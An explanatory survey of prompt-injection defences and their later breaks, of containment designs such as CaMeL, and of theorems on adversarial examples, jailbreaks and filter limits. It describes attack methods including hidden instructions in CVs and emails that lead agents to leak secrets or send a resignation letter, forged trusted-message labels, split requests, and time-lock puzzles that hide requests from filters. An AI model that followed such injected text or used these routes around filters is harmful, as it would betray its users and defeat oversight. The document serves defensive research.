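SecAlign tried to improve on StruQ by showing the model what to avoid. For each input containing an injected instruction, its developers trained the model to prefer an answer that obeyed the real instruction over an answer that obeyed the injected one. In their tests, hand-written attacks never succeeded, and automated ones mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. David Wagner, who had helped to break ten detectors and seven other image defences in 2017 and 2018, worked on both StruQ and SecAlign, and both teams tested their defences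 against automated attacks.

Other researchers soon got much worse results. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that several developers had tested their defenses mainly with a single injected instruction to print a fixed phrase. With more varied tasks, existing attacks succeeded against StruQ, SecAlign and the instruction hierarchy, and adaptive attacks succeeded more often. StruQ and SecAlign also made models considerably worse at general tasks. Their developers had missed this because they compared the defended and undefended models with a third model, and two poor models can score equally well in such a comparison.

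*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) explained that SecAlign had looked so strong because the older automated search relied on gradients that gave it almost no useful guidance. Gradients had similarly failed to guide attacks on some image defences. Pandya's team instead used the model's attention, which sets how much each token draws on the others, and searched for a few extra tokens that would concentrate it on the injected instruction. The attack succeeded 75% of the time on one model trained with SecAlign and 57% on another.

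| Defence | Attack success in the developers' tests | Success of later adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | under 2% with the best technique | over 95% |
| StruQ | under 2% by hand, up to 58% automated | 100% |
| SecAlign | 0% by hand, mostly under 10% automated | 57% and 75% on two models |

The later results for spotlighting and StruQ come from *The Attacker Moves Second*, and all the tests differed in their tasks and rules. Pandya's attacker had the model's weights and knew the entire prompt, which the researchers themselves say is often unrealistic. Even so, attackers can add text more freely than they could alter pictures in the image experiments, because a change to a picture has to stay small to escape notice, while few people will notice a few more words in a long web page. The attacks on SecAlign worked better with more tokens.

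### What Google found when it attacked Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind tested a more realistic attacker, who has no access to the weights and does not know the victim's private information. A user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar entry that the attacker has written, in a conversation that also contains a secret, such as a passport number. The attack counts as successful only if Gemini uses one of its tools to send that secret to the attacker, and the same text has to work across hundreds of different conversations.

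At least one of three automated attack methods succeeded more than 70% of the time in every scenario against Gemini 2.0 with no defences. Finding a highly effective attack text cost less than $10. The team then tested eight defences, one at a time. Three of the four that altered the prompt, including spotlighting, helped only slightly. The fourth, a plain warning placed after the untrusted text, worked much better, but it told the model never to reveal private information, which would be awkward for a user who wanted to send somebody a passport number. Attacks adapted to the defence did at least as well as unadapted ones in 16 of 24 comparisons. They did worse in the other eight, probably because the defence disrupted the search for effective attacks without making the model any safer.

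Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on many thousands of successful attacks paired with the correct responses. Shi and colleagues report that this made the model harder to attack without noticeably reducing its other abilities. This was a better result than the image research suggested, since robust image classifiers lose some accuracy on ordinary images. Greater capability alone did not make models harder to attack, and models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

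They still called the vulnerability "not fully solvable" by training alone, and described this as the academic consensus. The four papers they cite are about adversarial examples. One, by Ilyas and colleagues, explains why image classifiers are fragile but does not prove that they must remain so. The citations therefore support a fairly well-informed forecast based on experience with a related problem, but do not prove that training can never succeed.

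### The NCSC's argument

David C's article of 8 December 2025 offered a reason to expect failure that did not depend on the record of attacks. The argument runs as follows:

1. SQL injection and similar flaws occur when a system mistakes data for instructions.
2. In those systems, instructions and data are different kinds of thing. Engineers can therefore enforce the difference, for example with parameterised queries or with processors that tag each part of memory according to its purpose.
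3. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Nothing in that process distinguishes an instruction from data.
4. Detecting injections, training the model to give priority to real instructions and marking the data all try to lay a distinction over a technology that does not have one.
5. Prompt injection may therefore never be mitigated as completely as SQL injection can be.

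David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy instead. This is an old computer security term for a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The job candidate has no right to approve interviews, but the recruiting assistant may have, and the candidate can try to use that authority through the CV. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so its owners have to limit how often it is confused and how much damage results.

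Most of the practical advice follows from this. The system around the model should use ordinary software to restrict what the model can do, whatever it has read. David C likes the rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that once a model reads text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. Operators should also log failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually need several tries. They should be wary of any product that promises to stop injection, and of filters that look for known phrases, since attackers can reword an injection endlessly. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

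David C's certainty varies within the article. He writes that injection "may never" be totally mitigated and that there is "a good chance" it won't be, and he introduces his point about the confusable deputy with "I'd argue". But in the same passage he then says flatly that the risk cannot be mitigated, and he tells developers to treat it as one that will remain. The flat statements make sense as instructions to people designing systems now, but they would go beyond his argument if read as predictions about all future models.

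### Whether a model could learn the boundary

The third step is true, but it proves less than it seems to. "Predicting the next token" describes what a model outputs, not how it arrives at the prediction. GPT-3 learned the rules of French well enough to translate, although nobody built them in. A model could in principle learn to predict only the tokens a faithful assistant would write, and it would then ignore the hidden line in the CV even without a separate mechanism for doing so.

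Models can also sometimes detect where text came from. StruQ's filter removes forged markers, so the genuine ones reliably show where the data begins. Wallace and colleagues suggest going further by changing how the model represents text from each level. The difficulty is getting the model to respect the boundary for every possible input, including inputs found by searching for failures. Image classifiers have the same difficulty, even though they don't predict tokens. The poor record of trained defences against adaptive attacks is therefore better evidence for pessimism than the design of language models, but it shows only that nobody has succeeded so far.

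Another obstacle would remain even if a model recognised data perfectly. A database can treat a customer's name as an inert value because the name never needs to change what the command does, but the recruiting assistant has to let the CV change its answer. Some tasks also require the model to do what the untrusted text asks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) mentions a user who tells an email assistant to reply with whatever information the sender has requested. The assistant then has to obey the sender up to a point, and no marker can show where that point is. For such tasks, people would have to agree on what counts as a failure before anyone could offer a fix in the strict sense.

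Narrower tasks are more promising. Wallace and colleagues observe that when a developer wants a text summarised or translated, the text contains no instruction that the model should follow. A boundary learned for those tasks could be simple and might hold more reliably than a general one.

### OpenAI compares injection to scams

Two weeks after the NCSC article, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its work on Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf, often while logged in to the user's accounts. The company wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It expected to keep working on the problem for years.

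OpenAI had nevertheless built a language model to attack its own agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, sends it to a simulator, and gets back a full record of how the agent would have reasoned and acted. Outside attackers cannot see that reasoning. The model can revise the injection several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewarded successful attacks, and it found some that led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps.

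In OpenAI's example, the attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and sends the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, released it to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around it.

Training a model against attacks makes sense even if its developer never expects to eliminate them, just as it makes sense to teach staff to recognise phishing. OpenAI's stated aim was to make attacks harder and more expensive. But it published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders could not judge how much harder attacks had become.

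The comparison with scams is useful, but in one respect it makes agents seem less vulnerable than they are. Two employees who receive the same fraudulent email may react differently, and one may warn the other. Every copy of an agent runs the same model, so an injection that works on one user's copy will probably work on many others. Shi and colleagues focus on these reusable attacks because an attacker can prepare one with little effort and use it against many people at once. On the other hand, OpenAI can retrain every copy of its agent within days of finding a new attack, and no employer can retrain its staff that quickly.

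The two organisations also gave different advice. David C told organisations that could not accept the remaining risk to consider not using a language model. OpenAI told Atlas users to stay logged out of accounts the agent did not need, check its actions before confirming them, and give it narrow instructions rather than broad ones such as dealing with all their email. These precautions reduce the harm an attack can do, but they leave much of the containment to users.

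### Stopping injection outside the model

Under either position, a system could still be secure even if its model is vulnerable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, whose group included researchers from Google, IBM and ETH Zurich, think this is possible if developers give up some flexibility. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. Their rule is that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action.

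The most ambitious design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. A small task from the paper on design patterns illustrates its principle. A user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. An ordinary agent reads the calendar and then decides what to do next. If an outsider has sent an invitation with hidden instructions, the agent may send the schedule to the outsider or do something else entirely.

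Under the safer design, a model that has seen only the user's request writes a complete program before anything opens the calendar:

```
entries = get_calendar(day = "today")
summary = second_model("Lay these entries out neatly", entries)
send_email(to = "john.doe@company.com", text = summary)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. It fetches the calendar entries and passes them to a second model, which tidies up the text but has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything. Finally, the software emails the result to the address in the program. The model that wrote the program never receives the entries, so nothing in them can make it change the program.

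This design provides a kind of guarantee that training has not. Even if the hidden instructions completely take over the second model, the software will still send only one email, to John Doe. The design is a fix in the strict sense for that particular failure, if the software has no bugs of its own. It works for much the same reason as a parameterised query.

The guarantee does not cover what the email contains. The outsider can still invent a meeting, remove a real one, or add a message asking John Doe to approve a payment. If John Doe also uses an AI assistant, the email might carry an injection to it. The choice of recipient is protected only because the user named him. If the user instead asks the assistant to tell "my regular collaborators" about a holiday, the program has to work out the addresses from past emails and meetings, which outsiders can influence. When the user wants to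 answer an attacker's email, hidden text in it might get the assistant to look up confidential material and conceal it in the reply. The design also does not protect a user who unknowingly pastes hostile text into the original request.

Asking the user to approve each action would catch some of these attacks, but people who get too many requests stop reading them carefully. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that CaMeL's record of how data moves through the program could make those requests more precise.

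### Six patterns and what they give up

The program-writing approach is one of six patterns in the paper. All six restrict the model, and they differ in how much an injection can still achieve:

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results; a hostile request can trigger the wrong permitted action |
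| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content that those actions use |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted text only by reference, and a model without tools reads it | Falsify what the second model returns |
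| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program, and ordinary software runs it | Falsify the data in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

The loss of usefulness depends on the job. An email assistant loses little, because strangers' emails should rarely determine which actions it takes. An assistant that answers questions from a database loses more, because a fixed plan prevents it from trying another query after seeing that the first didn't answer the question. Programming is harder still. The safest design in the paper lets a coding agent see only a strictly formatted description of other people's software, without the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. An agent like Atlas, which people buy because it can do almost anything on almost any website,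 hardly fits these patterns.

A map-reduce design would partly protect the recruiting assistant. A separate model reads each CV and returns only a score, or a few facts such as years of experience, and ordinary software then ranks the candidates. No CV can affect how the assistant treats another, so a candidate can't have rivals removed from the list. But the hidden line that asks for a 10 may still raise the candidate's own score.

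Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this, and for a similar design they point out that a candidate could also rise in the ranking by sending an especially good-looking CV. That seems to understate the problem, because a recruiter can see a lie about years of experience by reading the CV, whereas a hidden instruction may get the top score for a CV that is honest and quite unsuitable. They do suggest that the system show the passage supporting each fact, which would expose the trick if the recruiter checked. As with the email to John Doe, the design limits the damage to one item but doesn't guarantee that the item is right.

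### Trusted labels in 2026

Developers have continued to train models to trust some sources of text more than others, and this has given attackers a new target. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that models now trust the developer's and the user's messages more and tool output less, partly because of deliberate training and partly because models in the training data nearly always obey the developer's messages. An attacker therefore gains more than before by making tool output look like a message from a more trusted source. The ChatInject attack did this by forging the format of such messages, and the Phantom attack caused similar confusion with retrieved documents. Because the model will give more weight to any text with a privileged label, the software that assembles the prompt has to label every piece of text correctly.

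Labelling text correctly is easier than getting a model to follow the labels. Ordinary software can strip forged labels from incoming text, as StruQ's filter did in 2024, and engineers can check that it does so. They still have no comparable way to check that a model will follow a correct label every time. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tries to make models follow labels more reliably by training them on five levels of authority, and by penalising a violation more heavily when a tool's output overrides a safety rule than when it overrides something minor. Earlier published methods used only three or four levels.

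## Proofs that attacks always exist, and what they assume

Since 2018, theorists have tried to prove that adversarial examples, jailbreaks or prompt injection cannot be fixed in some kinds of system. Most of their proofs depend on one assumption that real classifiers or language models may not meet.

### Images on a high-dimensional sphere

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, argued from geometry. An image with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space. In their simplest case, all images lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and a classifier divides that surface into regions, one for each label. An image is safe if the classifier labels it correctly and no point within distance ε along the surface has a different label.

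The proof picks a label whose region covers at most half the sphere. Everything outside that region then covers at least half. Attackable images are those within ε of this outside part, so the question is how much a margin of width ε adds to it. A classical theorem shows that it adds least when the outside part is exactly a half-sphere. On an ordinary globe, a margin of 0.1 along the equator would add about 5% of the surface. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so the same thin margin takes in almost everything, and the safe images have to fit into what is left:

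```
share misclassified or attackable  ≥  1 − V × √(π/8) × e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2)
```

V measures how concentrated the images of that class are. It is 1 if they are spread evenly over the sphere, and 1,000 if they are packed a thousand times more densely at their densest point. Take n = 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture, and ε = 0.1, about a sixteenth of the typical distance between two random points on the sphere:

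```
√(π/8) × e^(−3,071 × 0.01 / 2)  ≈  0.627 × e^(−15.36)  ≈  0.00000013
```

With V = 1, at most one image in about seven million could be safe, whatever the classifier. But if the images of a class filled only a ten-millionth of the sphere, V would be ten million, and the formula would give a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Natural images are almost certainly more concentrated than that, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whereas a random point in the space looks like static. Shafahi and his co-authors accept that nobody can know the exact value of V for real images.

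They also proved a version for a cube, which fits images better because each pixel value has a minimum and a maximum. This version is weak for the kind of limit used in the usual CIFAR-10 test, which lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 steps out of 255. At that limit, the simple form of the bound is negative even for evenly spread images, so it guarantees nothing. A tighter form helps only when a class takes up a small share of the cube. The theorem therefore does not explain why the best-defended models still fail on a quarter of attacked images.

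The same paper weakens the popular explanation that images with more pixels are inherently easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues proved that replacing every pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of identical pixels leaves the fundamental limit unchanged, relative to the size of the image, even though it adds thousands of dimensions. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about as many values as CIFAR-10 pictures, yet classifiers for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures. They call the question in their own title "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the images, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured.

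Some later theorems concern particular kinds of networks instead of every possible classifier. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers networks with random weights and cites similar results for trained two-layer networks.

### When accuracy depends on fragile clues

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues looked for the limit in the information in the data. In their toy problem, a classifier chooses between two labels. It has one strong clue, which points to the right label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Each weak clue leans only slightly towards the right label, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker can shift every clue a little, which hardly affects the strong clue but makes all the weak ones lean towards the wrong label.

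Suppose that a classifier gets 99% of ordinary examples right. The strong clue is wrong in 5% of examples, and the weak clues nearly always contradict it there. Since the classifier errs on at most 1% of all examples, it can side with the strong clue in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Now the attacker reverses the weak clues. The 95% of examples in which the strong clue is right look exactly like the earlier conflicts, so the classifier still sides with the strong clue at most a fifth of the time:

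```
0.95 × 0.20  =  0.19
```

Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. (In the other 5% of examples, both kinds of clue now mislead. A classifier could get those right only by making more mistakes on ordinary examples.) In general, the cap is 19 times the classifier's ordinary error rate, so a classifier with 96% accuracy could reach 76% under attack.

The 19% figure makes the theorem look bleaker than it is. A classifier that uses only the strong clue scores 95% with or without an attacker, so robustness in this problem means giving up less than five percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy under attack collapses only for classifiers that use the weak clues to gain those last few points.

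The result depends on the assumption that no robust clue is right more than 95% of the time, which Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge they built into the problem. If photographs contain enough robust information to identify nearly every object, the trade-off need not exist. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that for another simple problem, linear regression without noise, a training method called robust self-training removes the trade-off entirely. Defended image classifiers lose a few percentage points of ordinary accuracy, as expected from the toy problem, but inefficient training could cause the same drop.

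### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) listed four possible reasons why every known method produced vulnerable classifiers. There might be no robust classifier, finding one might take too much data, finding one might take too much computing, or researchers might not have found the right method yet. The paper proved that the computing explanation is correct for at least one artificial task.

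In that task, two classes of points form nearly identical bell-shaped clouds in a high-dimensional space. The classes are far apart in a few randomly chosen directions, and anyone who knew those directions could build a classifier that tolerates large changes to its inputs. But the data along those directions shares many statistics with an ordinary bell curve. An algorithm that learns from statistics of the data would therefore need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions to learn such a classifier. Most common learning methods work this way, including the gradient-based training of neural networks. A simple non-robust classifier is easy to learn, so ordinary training would produce an accurate model that is open to attack.

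A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), replaced the restriction on algorithms with a standard cryptographic assumption. In its task, the hidden classifier can tolerate changes about as large as the examples themselves.

Both results show that robust learning can be intractable, but neither gives much reason to think that learning to recognise cats robustly is intractable. The tasks in both were designed to hide the robust information, and nobody has shown that it is similarly hidden in photographs. Lack of data is an unlikely obstacle, because Bubeck and colleagues also proved that a fairly small number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists, under common assumptions about the data and with unlimited computing.

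Computational difficulty can protect the defender as well. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a classifier with many adversarial examples that an attacker with limited computing power would rarely find. Encryption is secure for a similar reason, since the right key exists but nobody can find it fast enough.

### Randomised smoothing

Other proofs guarantee that no attack of a certain size exists. Randomised smoothing is the most adaptable of these methods, because it works with almost any classifier. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and answers with the most common label. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can change only by a limited amount, which anyone can calculate.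 Cullen and colleagues give the distance within which the answer cannot change:

```
r  =  (σ / 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b) ]
```

Here σ is the strength of the noise, a is a cautious estimate of the winning label's share of the vote, and b is a cautious estimate of the runner-up's share. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a strength of 0.5, the winner gets 90% and the runner-up 10%:

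```
r  =  0.25 × [ 1.28 − (−1.28) ]  =  0.64
```

No change with a total size below 0.64 can alter the answer, where total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Apart from a small statistical error from estimating the vote, this is a fix in the strict sense for that image and for changes below that size. It holds against every attacker, including one who knows everything about the defence.

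The radius is small, however. A change of 0.64 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture shifts each value by about 3 steps out of 255. An attacker allowed 8 steps per value can make a change of 1.74. The winning label would need about 99.97% of the vote to rule that out with the same noise. Stronger noise would extend the radius but also make the picture harder to recognise.

This is one reason certification has stayed narrow. It also takes many runs of the model for each image. Methods that trace every possible change through the network give exact guarantees, but they need special training and become impractical for large models. Certificates for small pixel changes generally do not cover a rotated picture. Cullen and his co-authors add that a published certificate can help attackers by showing how far from an image they need to search. Certification is even less suited to jailbreaks and prompt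 injections, because an attacker can rewrite the text completely and has no reason to stay close to any original.

Certificates don't contradict the theorem about spheres, because it guarantees almost nothing for highly concentrated images. Many of those images could still be safe.

### People as evidence that robust vision is possible

Bubeck and colleagues point to people as evidence that a robust classifier can exist. People recognise objects with few errors, and changes that make a network misclassify an image usually don't affect their answers. If a brain can do this, geometry can't make it impossible for natural images. The argument shows that robust vision is possible, but not that anybody can train a network to achieve it.

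Experiments have made human vision look less secure. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second, and found that changes designed to fool networks also led people to make more mistakes. The human test on CIFAR-10 described earlier suggested that the best accuracy people could reach on attacked pictures is probably well below perfect. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than networks on some image benchmarks, possibly because people do not use the fragile patterns that networks rely on.

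Nobody has attacked a person the way researchers attack networks, which would require calculating how each pixel affects an individual brain and then testing thousands of small adjustments on it. People have therefore been shown to resist only the equivalent of transfer attacks, which are designed against one model and tried on another. Many image defences that have since been broken would also have passed that test. For language, the human example gives little reason to expect robustness, since phishing still works on people.

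### A long enough prompt

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known theorem about language models. It treats a model as a blend of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before any prompt, the bad source has a small weight, α. Each sentence of a prompt shifts the weights because it is evidence about which source is writing. Three insults in a row, for example, make a fourth more likely. An attacker can therefore raise the bad source's weight by supplying sentences that the bad source would be likely to write and the good source would not.

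The model's behaviour gets a score from −1 to +1. To bring this score within ε of the bad source's, an attacker needs a prompt of at most this many sentences:

```
length  =  (1/β) × [ ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 ]
```

β measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart. Training that makes bad behaviour ten times rarer adds ln(10)/β, or about 2.3/β, to the length. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for Llama models, so a tenfold reduction in bad behaviour adds about 0.1 to 0.5 of a sentence, and a millionfold reduction adds fewer than three sentences. They estimated the starting weight of the bad source at between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. With ε = 0.1, the formula then gives a length of one to seven sentences.

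They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. Since nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, they trained a copy to behave badly and used its writing to prompt the original. The original began behaving badly after about three sentences, close to the prediction, and adding an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They estimated that β was five times smaller in a model without safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, which would make it easier to elicit with a prompt.

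Any model can be written as a blend of two sources, so that assumption always holds. The theorem also requires the bad source to stay bad whatever text comes before it, and to remain distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt gets. A model trained to recognise a run of abusive sentences as an attack might not meet these conditions. The experiments scored only the next sentence, and they covered disagreeable behaviour and hostility to immigration, which are much easier to imitate than expert advice on weapons. The theorem also applies only to the model itself, so a separate classifier that checks the output could still block the answer.

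The proof by Wolf and colleagues does not apply if the bad behaviour has a probability of exactly zero. *TRAP* (2026) proves that instructions and training cannot reduce the probability to zero for a model that uses private information in its prompt and gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, as language models normally do. A probability above zero may still be too small to matter in practice, so this result is worrying only if longer attacks keep raising the probability, as Wolf and colleagues predict. Leaving dangerous facts out of the training data is probably the closest anyone has come to a probability of zero.

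### What a filter cannot see

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments against relying on a separate filter to catch any behaviour that training can't remove.

Glukhov and his colleagues began with programs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the reasoning behind Cohen's proof about viruses. It shows that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it behaves in some forbidden way. A filter therefore cannot correctly judge everything that a coding model might write. Glukhov's team concedes that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory.

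Their second argument also covers text of limited length. A user asks the model to encrypt its answer with a key that the user knows, so the filter receives only scrambled text. Any text could be the scrambled form of something forbidden, so a filter that judges answers by their meaning, without the key, would have to block everything or nothing. The argument assumes a filter that checks only the answer and a model that can carry out arbitrary transformations accurately, which is realistic once the model can run code. Glukhov and colleagues state that the proof does not cover filters that also examine the request. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers are filters of this kind. An operator can also refuse any answer the filter can't read, though this also blocks some people with honest uses for encryption.

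Splitting a harmful request into harmless parts is harder to stop. A user could ask in separate conversations for the components of a malicious program, each of which is useful in ordinary software, and then assemble them. Each answer is acceptable on its own, so even a perfect filter that checked answers one at a time would let them all through. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) automated this attack by having one model break a forbidden question into parts, put them to another model and combine the answers. It also describes a defence that provably limits how much forbidden information leaks, but a tighter limit makes the model less useful.

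This argument assumes so little about the technology that it would apply equally to a human librarian. How much it matters in practice depends on whether the attacker knows which parts to ask for and how they fit together. In the extreme case, a user could spell out any forbidden text using a model that gives out only single letters, but the user would have to know the text already. Operators can reduce the risk by linking a user's conversations, but this doesn't work if the user opens several accounts or uses models from different companies.

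### Filters weaker than the model

Companies want filters to be cheap, so they usually make them much smaller than the model they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that this size gap can make a filter fail. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that lets someone quickly lock a message that nobody can open without a long computation.

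The attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle. A scrambled block of text would look suspicious, so the attacker hides the puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking message. There are many natural ways to phrase such a message, and the sequence of choices between them can encode the puzzle. The model has time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the request, but a filter that runs much faster cannot solve it, so it cannot tell the message from an innocent one.

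The cryptographic assumption is reasonable, and filters usually are weaker than the models they guard. The assumption about the model is more doubtful, because the researchers designed it to look for hidden puzzles and obey them, behaviour they call contrived. The theorem proves that such a model could exist, and therefore that filters weaker than the models they guard cannot protect every possible model, but it does not show that any model on sale behaves this way. The researchers reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing a supposedly theoretical flaw that thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. A milder version of the attack already exists, since some jailbreaks rely on codes that the main model can read and its filter cannot.

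Ball and colleagues conclude that filters need access to the model's internals. Anthropic's 2026 system has partial access through its probe. Another theorem by Ball and colleagues covers filters that check answers, and it holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, such as in a long business plan that quietly excludes some kinds of customer. Harm is much easier to recognise in an explicit recipe for a weapon.

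### The Defense Trilemma

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) concerns defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. The theorem is that no such defence can have all of these properties:

- it is continuous, meaning that it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways;
- it leaves every safe prompt unchanged;
- it makes every prompt safe.

Suppose that each prompt has a danger score and that any prompt scoring below 0.5 is safe. The defence must leave safe prompts unchanged, including a series of prompts that score 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, approaching a prompt that scores exactly 0.5. If the defence is continuous, it must also leave the prompt scoring 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt is not safe. The proof assumes that the space of prompts is connected, so that a path of gradual changes leads from safe prompts to unsafe ones.

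Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the theorem, but it cannot check whether real defences are continuous, and most don't have to be. A filter that lets one prompt through and replaces a nearly identical one with a refusal is not continuous, and Bhatt and colleagues exclude such filters from the theorem, along with safety training and checks on the output. Text also consists of separate tokens, so prompts cannot get arbitrarily close to one another. Bhatt and colleagues also give a version of the theorem for separate items, in which a complete defence has to turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Any filter that replaces dangerous prompts with a standard message already does this, without obvious harm.

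A test in the paper shows how much depends on continuity. The researchers sorted prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo into a grid according to how indirect they were and how much authority they claimed. Of the 82 cells with data, 66 were unsafe. They then simulated a discontinuous defence that could move each prompt a limited number of steps across the grid. When the limit was one step, 55 cells stayed unsafe. This fell to 3 cells with five steps and none with eight. The test shows that the theorem doesn't rule out such a defence, but not that the defence would work, because moving a point on a grid is much easier than rewriting a real prompt while keeping its meaning.

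Even where the theorem applies, the guaranteed failure may be trivial. The prompt that gets through is exactly at the threshold, which an operator can set low enough to make that prompt harmless. A stronger version proves that some clearly unsafe prompts remain unsafe after the defence rewrites them, but it assumes that danger rises steeply compared with how far the defence can lower it.

### Prompt injection in 2026

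The NCSC's argument that language models have no boundary between instructions and data now has a formal counterpart. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models that turn trusted and untrusted text into the same kind of internal representation. If the two kinds of text produce overlapping representations, nobody can always tell from a representation where the text came from. With equal amounts of each, the best possible guess has this error rate:

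```
error  =  ½ × (1 − TV)
```

TV is 1 when the representations never overlap and 0 when they are distributed identically. If it were 0.98, the best guess would be wrong 1% of the time. Overlap is certain for single words out of context, because "the" starts out as the same numbers in an instruction and in an email. But the model then combines each word with its position and surroundings, which could reveal its source. Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains after this step. They also argue that a finite amount of training cannot, on its own, guarantee correct behaviour on an unlimited number of rewordings. This is a weaker result than proving that every model must have a usable flaw.

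Pant and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, block the influence of one on the other, or leave decisions about tools to outside software. It therefore supports the NCSC's advice, but it doesn't prove that the flaw is a permanent feature of AI.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give an informal argument that would hold even if models separated instructions from data better. In their example, an email asks an assistant to process a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The assistant cannot check whether this is true. If it acts on such claims, liars will exploit it, but if it ignores them, it will refuse some genuine requests. Their attacks based on false context succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted over 99% of fixed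 attacks.

They also tested a version of SecAlign, the defence that trains models to ignore injected instructions. In the test, the user asked only for a summary, and the email claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. The defended model sent a reply 88.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the undefended one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have covered only the obvious signs of an injection.

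As with harmful requests split into parts, the difficulty here is missing information. A human clerk would face it too, but could phone the head of department to check. An assistant that can verify a claim through a channel the attacker doesn't control avoids this dilemma, although checking everything would make it slow and annoying to use.

Two papers from November 2026 prove that some forms of containment work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* analyses an agent supervised by ordinary software. As soon as the agent reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The paper counts a leak as a breach only if a reference agent could not also have produced it. By this definition, injections that each call one tool on a schedule fixed in advance cannot cause a breach, whatever the model does. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*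 proves a related theorem for any set of requests that the supervising software is certain to refuse once the agent may be under an attacker's influence.

The proofs in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* were written with the help of Claude and verified by the proof checker Isabelle. The guarantee excludes some cases, including a model that uses a secret to decide when to obey and a tool whose reply depends on what the agent sent it. It also restricts what the agent can do. For example, an assistant that loses its email tool when it opens a web page cannot email anyone a summary of that page.

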